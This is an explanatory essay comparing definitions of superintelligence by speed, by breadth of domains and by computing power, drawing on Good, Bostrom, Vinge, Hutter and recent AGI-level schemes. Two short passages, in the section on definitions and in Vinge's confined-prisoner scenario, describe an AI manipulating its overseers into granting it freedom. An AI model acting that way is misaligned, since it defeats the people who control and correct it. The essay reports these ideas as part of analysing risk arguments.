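# Defining superintelligence by speed, by range of problems and by computing power

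## What a definition of superintelligence has to settle

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that performs far better than human beings at cognitive work. Most writers on the subject have a machine in mind, though an altered brain or a group of closely connected minds could in principle qualify too. They disagree about what "far better" means. Some mean that the machine does what people do, but faster. Others count the range of tasks at which the machine beats people, or look for problems that it can solve and people cannot. A few ask whether one mind can have more computing power than another in the strict sense used in the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can calculate at all.

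### The definitions of Good and Bostrom

The idea of superintelligence is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing warned that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do, a remark quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".

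Good reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would design them better than any human engineer could. He concluded that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* also include his forecast that it was more probable than not that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

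The philosopher Nick Bostrom replaced Good's term with "superintelligence", the one now in general use. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include social skills and general wisdom as well as creativity in science. Bostrom deliberately left open whether the intellect runs on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no single person can, he did not regard them as intellects, and in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

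Bostrom's wording has changed. In a short essay, *Superintelligence* (2009), he wrote of "every significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book of the same title gives two versions. The first, which he offered as tentative, covers any intellect whose cognitive performance is far above that of humans in nearly all domains of interest. A chapter later he wrote of intellects that "greatly outperform the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains". As Wilks notes, Bostrom conceded that this is vague.

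| Definition | Superior to whom | At which tasks | By how much | In how much time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | any human, however clever | all intellectual activities | "far" | not stated |
| Bostrom, 1998 | the best human brains | practically every field | "much" | not stated |
| Bostrom, 2014, first version | humans | nearly all domains of interest | "greatly" | not stated |
| Bostrom, 2014, second version | the best current human minds | many very general cognitive domains | "greatly" | not stated |

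### What the wordings leave open

In the first version of 2014, "humans" could mean an average adult, a trained specialist or the best person alive. The difference is large, since the average adult cannot do the work at all in most specialised fields. The other wordings settle on the best, so a machine would have to beat a different champion in every field, which no human comes near to doing. It remains unclear whether it would also have to beat organisations. A machine could outdo every individual physicist and still achieve less than a large laboratory. The word "current" ties the comparison to people in the early twenty-first century, so the standard would not rise if people in 2100 thought better than people do now.

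The condition about tasks is there because, as Wilks explains, computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains, from arithmetic to chess. Bostrom gives the example of the chess program Deep Fritz, which is not a superintelligence because it is clever only at chess. For such cases he suggested naming the restriction, as in "engineering superintelligence", an intellect vastly better than the best human engineers at engineering. But "practically every" and "nearly all" permit exceptions without specifying how many fields a machine may fail at, or whether it matters which. Good permitted no exceptions. Read literally, his definition would cover even noughts and crosses, where no machine can do better than a careful person, who already plays perfectly.

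The words "far", "much" and "greatly" have no unit. Chess ratings measure how far a program is ahead of the world champion, but no comparable measure exists for general wisdom. There is also more than one way to be ahead. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of a baker, who can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Bostrom divided superintelligence into three forms along roughly these lines. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks far better.

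None of the four wordings in the table sets a time limit. Bostrom's remark about conversation suggests that he had one in mind, since the scientific community could in principle answer a question if given a few months. A machine that took fifty years to find a proof that human mathematicians would never find would be superior to them in one sense, but useless to anyone who needed the proof soon. Cost raises the same difficulty. The notes for an earlier meeting of the group, *Superintelligence Reading Group*, distinguish two meanings of "human-level": a machine may match a person's work at any price, or for no more than the person would cost. The same ambiguity applies to anything above the human level.

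### Why the choice matters

Suppose a company builds a system that proves theorems, writes software and designs computer chips far better than any specialist, but negotiates and teaches no better than an average adult. The system could fairly count as superintelligent under Bostrom's second wording of 2014, since mathematics and engineering are broad domains, but not under his 1998 wording, which lists social skills.

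Claims about risk also differ in whether they apply to this system. The claim that a superintelligence could talk its operators into giving it more freedom follows almost directly from the 1998 definition, but it is doubtful for this system. Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines is plausible for the system, because his argument requires superiority only in machine design. The system is still not ultraintelligent in his sense, which requires superiority in every intellectual activity.

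Thresholds in law and policy also depend on how superintelligence is defined. In 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar proposed a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The drafters of such a law must decide whether it covers a system like the one above. The bill lists several precursors of superintelligence, including recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system repeatedly improves its own intelligence. A regulator can look for that without first deciding how the system compares with people in every field.

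Forecasts are hard to compare for the same reason. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. In 1998, Bostrom argued that superhuman artificial intelligence would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first century. They were predicting slightly different events, so a machine could fulfil Bostrom's forecast without being ultraintelligent in Good's sense.

### Two meanings of computing power

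Bostrom's 1998 forecast relied heavily on computing power in the everyday sense of operations per second. He estimated that a human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 5 × 10³ synapses each, multiplied these by an average of 10² signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and got roughly 10¹⁷ operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had extrapolated from the retina and got 10¹⁴. By 2013 the fastest supercomputer, China's Tianhe-2, ran at about 3.4 × 10¹⁶, far above Moravec's estimate and somewhat below Bostrom's. That speed did not make it a superintelligence, and Bostrom had written that superintelligence also requires software.

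In the theory of computation, a machine's "power" is instead the range of problems it can solve, however long it takes. The standard model is the Turing machine, an abstract device that Turing described in 1936. It has an unlimited tape divided into squares, each of which holds one symbol or is blank, and a head that reads and writes one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table of rules determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

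A very small Turing machine can add one to a binary number. It starts on the rightmost digit. If the digit is 1, the machine writes 0, moves one square to the left and applies the same rule again. If it finds 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the digit before them to 1, which leaves 1100 (twelve) on the tape. A person with a pencil and squared paper could carry out each step, and Turing had such a person in mind when he designed the model.

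The adding machine does only one job, but Turing showed that some machines can do the job of any other. A Turing machine's rule table is a finite list, so one can write it on a tape as a string of symbols. A universal machine starts with another machine's table and input on its tape. It repeatedly looks up the rule for that machine's current state and symbol, makes the change on the part of its own tape that represents the other machine's tape, and records the new state. Its own rules never change. To make it behave differently, one changes the description on the tape, much as a laptop runs a new program without new wiring. Computer scientists call a system universal, or Turing-complete, if it can carry out any computation that any Turing machine can, given enough time and memory. A real laptop has a fixed amount of memory, so it is universal only if we ignore that limit.

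The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can calculate anything that one can calculate by following a definite procedure. Mathematicians call it a thesis because "definite procedure" is an informal notion, and a proof needs exact ones. The main evidence for it is that in the 1930s Turing, the American logician Alonzo Church and others defined the notion precisely in very different ways, and their definitions turned out to cover exactly the same problems.

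A problem is computable if some Turing machine solves it in a finite time. Some problems are not computable. Turing proved that no Turing machine can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop. But even a computable problem can take too long to solve in practice. Suppose someone has a message, its encrypted form and the encryption program, and wants the key, a string of 256 binary digits. They can find a key that fits by encrypting the message with each possible key in turn until the result matches. There are 2²⁵⁶ keys, about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, so the search is certain to end and the problem is computable. But a machine that tried 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about 3.7 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all, and the universe is only about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. A machine a million times faster would still need more than 10⁴⁵ years.

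A problem is feasible if one can solve it with the time and memory available in practice. What is feasible changes as hardware improves, and it also depends on the method. The figures above are for trying every key, and a flaw in a particular cipher could allow a much faster attack. Whether a problem is computable depends on neither the hardware nor the method.

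## A human-like mind that runs much faster

Making a machine faster lets it finish more computations in a practical amount of time, but doesn't change which ones are possible in principle. Speed is the only advantage of Bostrom's speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a person's brain, running on fast hardware. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but the example is useful because the emulation would have the same knowledge and blind spots as the original person and differ only in speed.

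### Bostrom's examples in numbers

Milan quotes Bostrom's figures for fast emulations in *On the potential of superfast minds*. At 10,000 times human speed, an emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

These figures are roughly right. At 10,000-fold speed, a book that takes ten hours to read would take 3.6 seconds. A thesis that takes four years, at 2,000 hours a year, would take 48 minutes, so an afternoon is more than enough. At million-fold speed, an eight-hour day contains eight million hours, or about 900 years, of uninterrupted thought. But someone who works 2,000 hours a year would need 4,000 years to work that many hours, so Bostrom's millennium is, if anything, too low.

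Bostrom's other example is less accurate. He imagines a friend dropping a teacup and writes that a mind running 10,000 times faster could watch it fall for several hours. An object falling from rest takes √(2h/g) seconds to fall h metres, where g is about 9.8 metres per second squared. A one-metre fall therefore takes 0.45 seconds, which the fast mind would experience as about 75 minutes. For the fall to last three subjective hours, the cup would have to start nearly six metres up. Bostrom's point still holds, since 75 minutes is long enough to order another cup and read a scientific paper.

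Such a mind would find people very slow. A one-second pause in conversation would last nearly three hours at 10,000-fold speed and more than eleven days at a million-fold. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that the mind might partly cope by having a very small body or by living in a virtual world.

Wilks objected that speeding up a mind does not speed up the body. If he used a superfast mind to compile statistics from a telephone directory, he would still turn the pages at the normal rate. He suspected Bostrom of assuming that a fast mind would come with a fast body, like that of the hero of H. G. Wells's story *The New Accelerator*, who takes a drug and moves so quickly that his friends seem to stand still. The objection is correct for a fast brain in an ordinary body. It matters less for an emulation, which could read the directory as a computer file but would still have to wait for anything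 that happens outside the computer.

According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom argues that digital minds could be fast partly because their components are about ten million times faster than neurons. This does not show that a whole mind could run a million times faster than a human one, because a computer may need a great many operations to simulate one event in one neuron.

### The fast-thinking dog

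The best-known objection is that speed only multiplies existing ability. It goes back to *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. Vinge called a mind that merely thinks faster than people "weakly" superhuman. He found "strong" superhumanity hard to describe, but thought it would be profoundly different. To illustrate, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He acknowledged that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

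Vinge thought that weak superhumanity could be dangerous. He imagined being confined to a house, with limited access to data, by masters who thought a million times more slowly. He argued that over some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would lead the masters to set them free unintentionally. At that ratio, ten years of planning would take just over five minutes of the masters' time. Vinge also guessed that a weakly superhuman mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At the same ratio, however, the mind would experience three weeks as about 57,000 years.

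In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) used the example of a dog to argue against the idea that the growing speed of computers would by itself make them more intelligent than people. A faster dog, he wrote, is still unlikely to play chess. He added that human intelligence depends on many other things, including years of experience and training, which a higher clock speed might not replace. Walsh expected machines to overtake people within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that their intelligence would then grow explosively.

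In *The Singularity May Be Near*, a point-by-point reply to Walsh, Yampolskiy (2017) noted that IQ tests are mostly timed, so a faster mind would score higher. That is true, but it shows little about the underlying ability. Without a time limit, the advantage disappears, and candidates still fail questions they do not know how to approach.

Yampolskiy also questioned whether the dog would fail. People have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and researchers have described people with near-normal abilities who were missing most of their brain. He inferred that brain structures may be more general than they look, and that a dog might play decent chess after thousands of years of training. The evidence is thin. The patients had human brains to begin with, so we can learn little from them about a species that never had human brain structures. Training also requires a teacher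 who knows chess, and Vinge's dog only gets more years of ordinary dog life. Yampolskiy called his argument speculation until someone can run the experiment on an accurately simulated dog.

His other comparison was with the Intel 286, a 1980s computer processor that is too slow to recognise live speech. A faster 286 could do it, because programmers know how to write speech-recognition software. People disagree about whether the dog's brain contains anything comparable for chess, and the answer doesn't depend on how fast the brain runs.

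Wilks similarly argued that speed alone cannot make a machine superintelligent, because very fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody considers them intelligent.

Bostrom's definition excludes both the dog and the calculator, because neither can do what a human mind can do, however fast it runs. They are counterexamples only to the cruder claim that any computing system becomes superintelligent if it runs fast enough. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that the possibility of brain emulation undermines the fast-dog argument. An emulation of a person who plays chess can play chess from the start.

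The definition is vaguer about which human mind it means. Pablo's *Speed superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, paraphrases it as a "typical" one. A typical adult cannot do research in mathematics. With a million-fold speed-up, that adult would have centuries to study, but nobody knows whether a person's understanding would keep growing for centuries or level off after a few decades. If it levelled off, the sped-up mind would produce an enormous amount of typical work, and Vinge's question about the dog would apply to people too. Emulating a leading mathematician instead could reduce the problem, although even that mathematician might run out of ideas.

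### What saving time is worth

In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) attributed to Bostrom the claim that a machine with a person's intelligence becomes a superintelligence if someone simply makes it faster and bigger. Davis objected that running faster only saves time. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can do anything that B can do if its users wait ten times as long.

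This is correct about what the two machines can eventually do. Some writers go further and argue that every difference in the quality of minds reduces to speed and memory. But the condition about waiting matters more as the speed ratio grows. At tenfold speed, a year of B's work takes A a decade, which is slow but possible. At a million-fold, a forty-year human career, at 2,000 hours a year, would take the faster mind just under five minutes, and one day of B's work takes A more than 2,700 years. No person lives long enough to match that day's work. A succession of people might, but each would first have to learn what the previous ones knew, and some of it would be lost.

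Waiting for an answer is also useless if it arrives after a deadline. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen quotes the computer scientists Lipton and Regan, who say there is little use in taking a week to compute tomorrow's weather. Speed matters in share trading too, and Wilks accepts that very fast trading programs have made fortunes, but he doubts that a superfast teacher or diplomat would be a great success. Pupils do not learn faster just because their teacher thinks faster, although the teacher could prepare far more carefully between questions.

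Whether Davis's objection holds therefore depends on the task. If a person could finish the job in time anyway, a faster mind is only a convenience. If the job would take longer than a lifetime, or has a deadline no person can meet, the faster mind can do what people in practice cannot.

### When the surroundings speed up too

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, a researcher in the theory of artificial intelligence, considered what would happen if not only the mind but also the world around it sped up. He distinguished a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computing resources, from an intelligence explosion of the kind Good predicted. He imagined a virtual society of software minds, which might begin as copies of human ones. He called its members insiders and the biological people watching them outsiders.

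Suppose all the extra computing power goes into running the virtual world faster, including everyone in it. The insiders would notice no change, because their thoughts would speed up at the same rate as their clocks. If they had a window onto the outside world, they would see the outsiders slow down but not become less intelligent.

The outsiders would see the insiders speed up. For a while they could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind until their equipment could no longer keep up. Hutter also argued that an advanced virtual society would have good reason to compress its information, and that maximally compressed information looks like random noise. The outsiders might therefore eventually be unable to recognise any intelligence in what they saw.

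Hutter quotes an argument by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in which researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so there would be infinitely many doublings within four years, though Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent a literally infinite number. By the researchers' own clocks, every doubling still takes two years, so only outsiders would see an explosion. The argument does not require any researcher to become cleverer.

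The results are different if only the mind or only its surroundings speed up. A mind that speeds up alone has more time to think about each observation, but receives fewer observations per hour of its own thinking. Hutter expected its decisions to improve, though perhaps only up to a limit set by the available information. Speeding up only the surroundings has the same effect as slowing the mind down, so the mind gets more information for each action and has less time to consider it.

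Hutter concluded that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. In noughts and crosses, a player who already plays perfectly gains nothing from thinking faster. In chess, a perfect strategy exists but finding it is not feasible, so extra speed can keep improving a program's moves. Many AI programs use anytime algorithms, which can return an answer whenever the user stops them and tend to return better answers the longer they run. If such a program has only one minute, it will tend to give a better answer if it runs faster.

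In all of Bostrom's examples, the mind runs fast while the world around it, including the falling teacup, keeps its usual pace. To be exact, his definition should measure speed by the clock of the people the system is compared with. Hutter's virtual society would then also qualify, as a group of fast minds. Its speed would make no difference to its members until they dealt with the outside world, for example by sending out the proof of a theorem an hour after someone asked for it.

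### How much a million-fold speed-up achieves

Speed helps far more with some problems than with others. Walsh argued that even exponential growth in computer performance cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster. The table shows how much larger a problem a machine can solve in the same time if it becomes a million times faster. In the table, n is the size of the problem, such as the number of items to sort or compare. The last row uses n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n.

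| Work needed for size n | Largest size solvable in the same time | If the limit was 50 before |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1,000,000 times larger | 50,000,000 |
| n² | 1,000 times larger | 50,000 |
| n³ | 100 times larger | 5,000 |
| 2ⁿ | about 20 units larger | about 70 |
| n! | a few units larger | 53 |

These figures come from setting the work for the new size, m, equal to a million times the work for the old size, n. If the work grows as n², then m² = 10⁶ × n², so m = 1,000n. If it grows as 2ⁿ, then 2ᵐ = 10⁶ × 2ⁿ, so m = n + log₂(10⁶) ≈ n + 20.

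Suppose a foundation has 50 proposals and wants the best combination that it can afford. There are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, combinations. A machine that checks a billion per second needs 13 days to check them all, and one that is a million times faster needs about a second. But in 13 days, the faster machine can check every combination of only about 70 proposals.

Branwen quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who used computational chemistry to make this argument. Chemists can buy trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they could in the 1950s, but many calculations are still hard because the amount of computation needed grows steeply with the size of the problem. Naam concluded that a sudden leap to a godlike intelligence is almost certainly impossible.

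Branwen replied that such results usually describe finding an exact answer in the worst case, while most useful work involves neither exact answers nor worst cases. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities and back to the start. Checking every route would take far too long for even a few dozen cities, but programs have found exact solutions for up to 85,900. For a world tour of 1,904,711 cities, by 2007 they had found a route at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible.

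People face the same mathematical limits. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who wrote that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem quickly, as long as their imperfect methods were better than ours. Chess and Go are extremely hard to play perfectly, and machines play both far better than any person.

A small lead may also matter a great deal. Branwen calculated from their ratings that the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo would score about 94% per game against world champion Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Treating that score as the program's chance of winning each game, he found that it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches.

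Walsh had partly anticipated this reply. He acknowledged that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case and that AI relies on heuristics, rules of thumb that usually work. But he argued that even a superhuman intelligence could not solve some classes of problem well, or even approximately. This is a fair point about the limits of speed, but it is not an argument against the definition, which does not require a speed superintelligence to solve every problem.

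The table also applies only if the method stays the same. A mind with centuries of extra thinking time could spend some of it looking for a better method, and one that needs n³ steps instead of 2ⁿ would help far more than another million-fold speed-up. If no better method exists, the search would fail.

### Experiments that run in real time

Some delays don't depend on computation. A cell culture grows and a patient recovers at the same rate however fast the researcher thinks. Suppose thinking takes up a fraction p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

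A ten-year project to develop a drug might involve four years of thinking and six years of trials. If the thinking became a million times faster, it would take about two minutes, but the project would still take six years, so it would be only 1.7 times faster overall. Even if thinking made up 99% of a project, faster thinking could never make the whole project more than 100 times faster. The researcher would experience the six years of trials as six million years with very little new information, the shortage that Hutter described.

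A fast mind could avoid some of this waiting. Vinge pointed out that natural selection has to test every change in the real world, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines to run such simulations much faster still. Simulation works if the mind already knows the relevant laws and measurements. Engineers can test a bridge design on a computer because they understand steel well, but nobody can simulate a new drug's side effects if those depend on facts about the body that no one has yet measured. The fast mind could still use its spare time to design better trials, and so need fewer of them.

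### A software project in 11 days

Programmers depend less on the physical world than drug developers do, because most of their experiments are computer runs. A project from May 2026 shows how much of a large gain in programming comes from speed. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes porting Bun, the widely used tool he created for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, mainly to prevent a class of memory errors. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner estimates that the port would have taken a small team of engineers a full year. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ported it in 11 days under his supervision.

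The comparison should be treated with some caution, because Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and the estimate of a year is his own. Outside evidence suggests that the port is in use. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) searched the installed file of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including parts of Bun. His search gives no evidence of how long the port took.

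Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three files, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, at least two others checked it for faults, and another corrected it. At the peak, they produced about 1,300 lines of code a minute.

Part of this is due to the speed of each copy. If all 64 copies were writing, each produced about 20 lines a minute. If only one in four was writing and the rest were checking, each writer produced about 80. Most programmers could not type even 20 lines of code a minute, let alone translate them.

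Much of the overall gain, however, came from parallel work. A year is about 33 times as long as 11 days. Suppose Sumner's "small team" means five engineers who each work 2,000 hours a year, or 10,000 hours in total. If all 64 copies had run day and night for 11 days, they would have worked about 16,900 hours, more than the engineers, but they did not all run the whole time. If 16 copies were active on average, they worked about 4,200 hours, and each was about 2.4 times as productive per hour as an engineer. On these assumptions, most of the 33-fold gain came from having more workers and from running them through nights and weekends.

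Writing the code took about two of the 11 days, according to *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* in The Pragmatic Engineer, so even if the copies had written it instantly, the port would have taken about nine. Much of the remaining time went on repairing the new code and running Bun's tests. Some of the tests take more than a minute each, and others write gigabytes of data to disk. Sumner had forgotten to raise a limit on disk speed, so one slow search could freeze the disk for minutes. The machine ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

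The copies also interfered with each other's work. Early on, some used commands that set aside or discarded unsaved changes in shared files, and Sumner had to prohibit those commands. A single mind working 64 times as fast would not have had this problem. It could also have sped up work that is hard to divide, such as deciding on the translation rules at the start. The port suited a group because Bun consisted of 1,448 separate Zig files, and the original program and its tests already determined what the new version had to do.

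## Better than humans in almost every domain

The most widely used definition of superintelligence compares how many kinds of work each mind does better, rather than how long each takes over the same work. In Bostrom's first wording of 2014, a superintelligence is far ahead of humans in nearly all domains of interest. A domain is a class of related tasks, such as chess, theorem proving or negotiation. Applying the definition means going through a list of domains and counting those in which the machine is far enough ahead.

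### Four decisions behind the count

Bostrom's wording doesn't specify which humans the machine must outperform, by how much, or in how many domains it may fall short. Anyone who wants to apply it by counting domains has to settle these points and list the domains.

Suppose the list has n domains. In domain i, the machine scores xᵢ and the comparison group averages μᵢ, with a standard deviation of σᵢ. (The standard deviation measures how widely the group's scores spread around their average.) The machine's lead is then

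zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

A machine passes a domain if it scores at least k standard deviations above the human average, and it is a superintelligence if it passes at least a share q of the domains. With k = 3 and q = 85%, a machine tested in 20 domains must be three standard deviations above the human average in at least 17 of them. With k = 1 and q = 60%, it must be one standard deviation above in at least 12. Both rules are readings of "better than humans in almost every domain", but a much weaker machine would satisfy the second.

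### Superintelligences and savants

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), the physician John Sotos contrasts a superintelligence with a "savant", a computing system that greatly exceeds human performance in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. Some writers call such systems "narrow superintelligence", but Sotos rejects the phrase because it is longer and muddles the established meaning of "superintelligence".

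He illustrates the contrast with two radar diagrams. Each has 20 points around its edge, one for each domain, and shows a system's performance in a domain as distance from the centre. A grey circle marks human performance. The hypothetical savant is outside the circle in two domains (10%), and the hypothetical superintelligence is outside it in 17 (85%).

This scheme has no name for a system that is ahead of humans in ten of the 20 domains, since ten is more than a few but well short of nearly all. Real systems may well fall into this gap. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes current AI models as superhuman in many respects, but not yet general enough to match a typical person across most cognitive tasks.

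### The Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets out a more detailed scheme. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The scheme grades a system's performance on six levels and separately classifies the system as narrow or general. The latest revision, from September 2025, renames Level 4 from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional".

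| Level | Standard | Example of a narrow system | Name of a general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | General Non-AI |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | simple rule-based programs | Emerging AGI |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | the voice assistant Siri | Competent AGI |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the grammar checker Grammarly | Expert AGI |
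| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | the Go program AlphaGo | Exceptional AGI |
| 5, Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | the protein-folding program AlphaFold | Artificial superintelligence |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. A system that writes English is compared with people who are literate and fluent in English. To be rated at a given level, a general system must reach it on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues don't specify what share that is, but they expect it to be very high, though below 100%, because people are generally intelligent despite failing at some tasks. Physical tasks are optional, but a general system must be able to learn new skills and should ask for help when it needs it.

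Level 5 is stricter than Bostrom's definition in that the machine must beat everyone, but more lenient in that a tiny lead is enough. Definitions also differ on the calculator, which Sotos classes as a savant and Morris and colleagues put at Level 0 because they do not regard it as AI.

The scheme also covers skills that humans lack. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superintelligence might decode thoughts from brain signals, make high-quality predictions from huge amounts of data, or communicate with animals. A machine that can do a task no human can do outperforms humans at it by definition, so including such tasks can inflate the share of domains it passes. For example, a machine that passes 12 domains out of 20 has a share of 60%. If someone adds ten tasks that it can do but humans cannot, it passes 22 out of 30, or 73%, without having improved at anything people do.

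Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out five degrees of generality for AI agents, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. A system that outperforms humans in half of the domains would therefore at least have a place on this scale. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for allowing only two degrees of generality.

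### Choosing the people to beat

A percentile means little unless we know who is in the sample. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) proposes testing AI systems on ten mental faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. A large sample of people, representative of all adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, would take the same tests under the same conditions.

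The highest profile Burnell and colleagues describe is the 99th percentile in all ten faculties. This is a much lower standard than the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Suppose one adult in 500 can do research mathematics. Those adults are all in the top 1% of the population, so a machine at the 99th percentile could be worse at research mathematics than any of them. Burnell and colleagues accept that no practical sample is likely to include the full range of human ability, and they would want further evidence before drawing conclusions from such a profile.

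A sample cannot show that a machine beats 100% of humans. Suppose the machine outperforms each of 1,000 adults picked at random. If 0.3% of all adults were better than the machine, the chance of picking none of them would still be about 5% (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰). In a country with 250 million adults, 0.3% is 750,000 people. In chess, the machine can play the world champion instead, but negotiation and teaching have no world champion to test it against.

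*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" cannot be part of a theoretical definition, because people differ in culture, education and access to tools, and because even a representative human is good only at the kinds of task people have adapted to. The first point is a good reason to specify the sample of people, as Burnell and colleagues do. The second matters less here, since the definition requires only that the machine be better than people, not that people be good at everything.

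Genewein and colleagues suggest that a system that only matched human experts, but did so across a broad set of tasks, would arguably also be a form of superintelligence. No single person comes close to that. For their own definition, however, they chose a far higher standard, the performance of large groups of experts.

### Uneven profiles

Researchers call an AI system "jagged" if it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that most people find easy. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose measuring jaggedness with the lead z. Their example uses two of Google's models and two tests, the AIME 2025 mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-1.

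| Model | Test | Human average | Standard deviation | Model's score | Lead (z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of a model's leads across the tests. It fell from 1.50 for the older model to 0.91 for the newer one, because the newer model improved most where the older one was weak. The index measures only unevenness, so a system that is equally bad at everything gets the best possible score, zero. The example uses two tests, far too few to characterise a model, and is meant only to illustrate the method.

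The figures also show how hard it is to test for "greatly". The AIME has 15 questions, and even a perfect score is only 2.5 standard deviations above the human average. On ARC-AGI-1, a perfect score is about 1.6 above. If "greatly" meant a lead of three standard deviations, no machine could pass either test. Harder tests would allow larger leads, but if every person scores zero, the standard deviation is also zero and the lead is undefined. For this reason, the paper suggests capping leads, perhaps at three. With a cap, however, a machine that is well ahead of people can get the same result as one that is vastly ahead.

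The 2026 paper treats a system's general ability as a floor and its particular strengths as spikes above it. The floor determines the system's level of AGI, so a machine that far surpasses every mathematician but plans no better than a typical adult is only Competent. The paper expects this unevenness, or jaggedness, to last, though it concedes that a sufficiently advanced system might learn to eliminate its own weaknesses.

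### Splitting and merging domains

The definition does not set boundaries between domains. The imaginary system from earlier far outdoes specialists in three technical fields but is only average at negotiation and teaching, so its score depends on how one divides the work into domains.

| List of domains | Domains passed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| theorem proving, programming, chip design, negotiation, teaching | 3 of 5 | 60% |
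| the same, with each of the three technical domains split into six | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| the same, with the three technical domains merged into one | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| the same, with negotiation and teaching each split into six | 3 of 15 | 20% |

The system has the same abilities in every row, but with a pass mark of 85%, it is a superintelligence only in the second. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this objection to definitions of AGI based on superior performance: people can enlarge or narrow the set of tasks after the fact, and the party making the claim chooses the tasks.

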